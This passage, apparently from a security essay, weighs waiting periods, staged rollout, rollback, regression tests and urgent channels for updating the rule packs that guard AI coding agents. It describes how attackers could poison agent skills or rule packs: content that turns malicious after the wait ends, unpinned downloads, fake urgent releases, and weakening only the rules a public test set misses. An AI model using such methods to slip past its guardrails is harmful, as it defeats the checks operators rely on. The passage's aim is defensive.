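| VS Code, for extensions | 2 hours | Manual updates, new installations and extensions from trusted publishers |
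| pnpm, an installer for npm packages | 1 day | A newer release, if no older one fits |
| Dependabot | 3 days | Security updates |
| Debian's testing version | 2 to 10 days | More urgent packages, within that range |

VS Code's two-hour wait would have been too short for at least half of Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases. pnpm's default wait is also weaker than it looks, because pnpm skips it when a package has no older release that fits the required version range. In recent versions, users who set the wait themselves get it without that exception.

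Few projects set a wait before Dependabot had a default one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot adopted a wait between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the configurations that still had a general wait, 64.3% set it to seven days.

Projects may have chosen that number without much thought about how long to wait. Warnings from security checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and Nesbitt reports that one such checker, zizmor, flags any wait under seven days by default. Many projects may therefore have taken their wait from another shared default. One project wrote `default` instead of `default-days`, so its setting didn't delay any updates.

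The waiting period for a rule update should also start when users could first install the release. For automation scripts on GitHub, Nesbitt found that Dependabot counted from the date of the underlying commit, so a release published yesterday from a 100-day-old commit would pass a seven-day wait immediately. Rule packs that users fetch from a code repository could have the same problem.

No fixed wait protects against content that becomes malicious after the wait ends, as AIR's marketing skill did. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes another demonstration, in which a harmless script named a package without fixing its version, so an attacker could later publish a malicious version. A wait would have to cover both the rule pack and everything it downloads. GitHub acknowledges that waiting also does little against a hidden backdoor that stays inactive for a long time.

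### If everyone waits

William Woodruff, who made an influential case for waiting periods in November 2025, argues that attacks can still be discovered within three days even if a three-day wait becomes standard. Brockmeier reports his two reasons. Security companies earn money by finding malware quickly, so they examine new releases without waiting for victims. Some users will also always want the newest version at once.

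In carlana's forum thread on *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Woodruff cites Trivy and LiteLLM as attacks that scanning companies, not victims, detected. LiteLLM is a poor example because the first report came from a company after one of its computers crashed. PyPI (2026) received 13 reports from worried users and says they sped up its response. Scanners might have found the release anyway, but people who installed it without waiting helped.

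Woodruff's argument is even weaker for rule packs, because probably no company makes money by noticing that a pack no longer blocks force pushes. Some faulty rules also cause trouble only in real work. If every user waited three days to install an update, a rule that blocked an ordinary command could go unnoticed until then and stop everyone's agents at once.

Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026) objects that people who wait before installing a release benefit from the harm to those who didn't know to wait. Paterson would instead have the registry hold every new release for a few days. Meanwhile, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who would notice if they hadn't made it. The hold would also protect people who install a package outside a project, where the project's own waiting period doesn't apply.

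Woodruff agrees that such a queue would be better, but thinks it would be hard to take instant publishing away from people who are used to it. That is less of a problem for rule packs, because their registries are new and few habits are established. The registry would still need an exception for urgent fixes, and an attacker might try to use that exception.

### What other safeguards can do

This table compares waiting with five other safeguards against the four ways a shared rule set can fail.

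| Safeguard | Common gap | Faulty update | Poisoned release | Stale copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Delays the fix | Helps if others find the fault first | Helps if someone withdraws the release in time | Adds to the delay |
| Pinning | Blocks the fix until someone moves the pin | Keeps out later faults | Keeps out later releases | Causes it |
| Staged rollout | Delays the fix for later groups | Limits the damage from visible faults | Limits the damage if early users notice | Adds a short delay |
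| Automatic rollback | May reopen a gap | Ends visible faults quickly | Can't recover stolen passwords | May restore an old copy |
| Regression tests | Stop a known gap from returning | Catch the faults they cover | Can reveal weakened rules | Reveal rules that no longer work |
| Urgent channel | Closes it sooner | Spreads mistakes faster | Gives the attacker a faster route | Shortens it |

Pinning a release in effect delays updates indefinitely, so it is safest for a team that has assigned a named person to review them.

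In a **staged rollout**, the publisher decides in advance who installs an update first, so finding faults doesn't depend on people who forgot to set a wait. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Staging is much less useful when an update removes protection. Suppose a pack has 100,000 users and its maintainer sends a new version to 1,000 of them for a day. The version lacks a rule that each user needs, on average, once in 10,000 days. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 needs it that day is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%, and that user would still have to notice the harm and report it. The maintainer would probably see no problem and send the version to everyone.

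Logging a new rule's matches before enforcing it is another form of staging. In March 2026 Cloudflare listed new firewall detections a week before their release and set them to log matches at first. But the 2019 outage showed that logging first doesn't make a rule safe to run everywhere at once.

**Automatic rollback** restores the previous version when errors or crashes increase, so it has to work while the new version is failing. Cloudflare's rollback plan in 2019 required it to build the firewall twice, and a crashed Windows machine couldn't simply download CrowdStrike's corrected file. A guardrail should keep its last working rules on the user's computer and load them if the new ones fail. Cloudflare's planned fixes after December 2025 include returning to a known good state when a configuration file is damaged, or letting traffic through without scoring it. For an agent that can delete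 a database, returning to the old rules is better than letting actions through unchecked.

**Regression tests** check each new version of a pack against a fixed set of harmful and harmless actions. In *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, Monperrus (2026) tested a rule that stops Claude Code from downloading a script and running it in one step. The rule blocked all five harmful commands in the test and allowed both harmless ones. Seven commands are too few to measure how much the rule misses, but running them before every release would reveal an edit that broke it.

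The most useful output is a list of actions that the old and new versions treat differently. A person should have to approve any change that allows an action the old version blocked. This comparison would have shown teams that Claude Code was about to allow routine pushes to the main branch. It is also the best of these safeguards against a poisoned release that removes a rule without notice. Users should keep some of their test actions private, because an attacker could read a public set and weaken only the rules it didn't cover.

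The outages suggest further tests. Cloudflare's tests needed a limit on processing time. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for the 21st piece of information, so none could expose the fault, and its checking program didn't run the rules in Falcon itself. A test of a rule pack should therefore trigger every rule at least once, in the program that users run. Teams should also repeat the tests when the agent's tools change.

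Routine updates can wait if urgent ones have a separate channel that skips the wait. Nesbitt describes a sensible version of this in Hex, the package manager for the Elixir programming language. Hex lifts the wait automatically when the installed version has a security advisory, so users don't stay on a release known to be unsafe.

An attacker who had stolen a maintainer's credentials would want to label a poisoned release urgent. Requiring a second person's approval would make that harder, though the October attack on LiteLLM showed that attackers can steal a reviewer's access too. The upstream could also allow urgent updates only to add temporary blocks, and not to add code or remove existing rules, which would limit what an attacker gains.

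An urgent block can still be faulty, so it needs a short trial too. In 2019 Cloudflare's monitoring raised its first alert three minutes after a faulty rule went out. A ten-minute trial on a small part of the network would probably have caught it.
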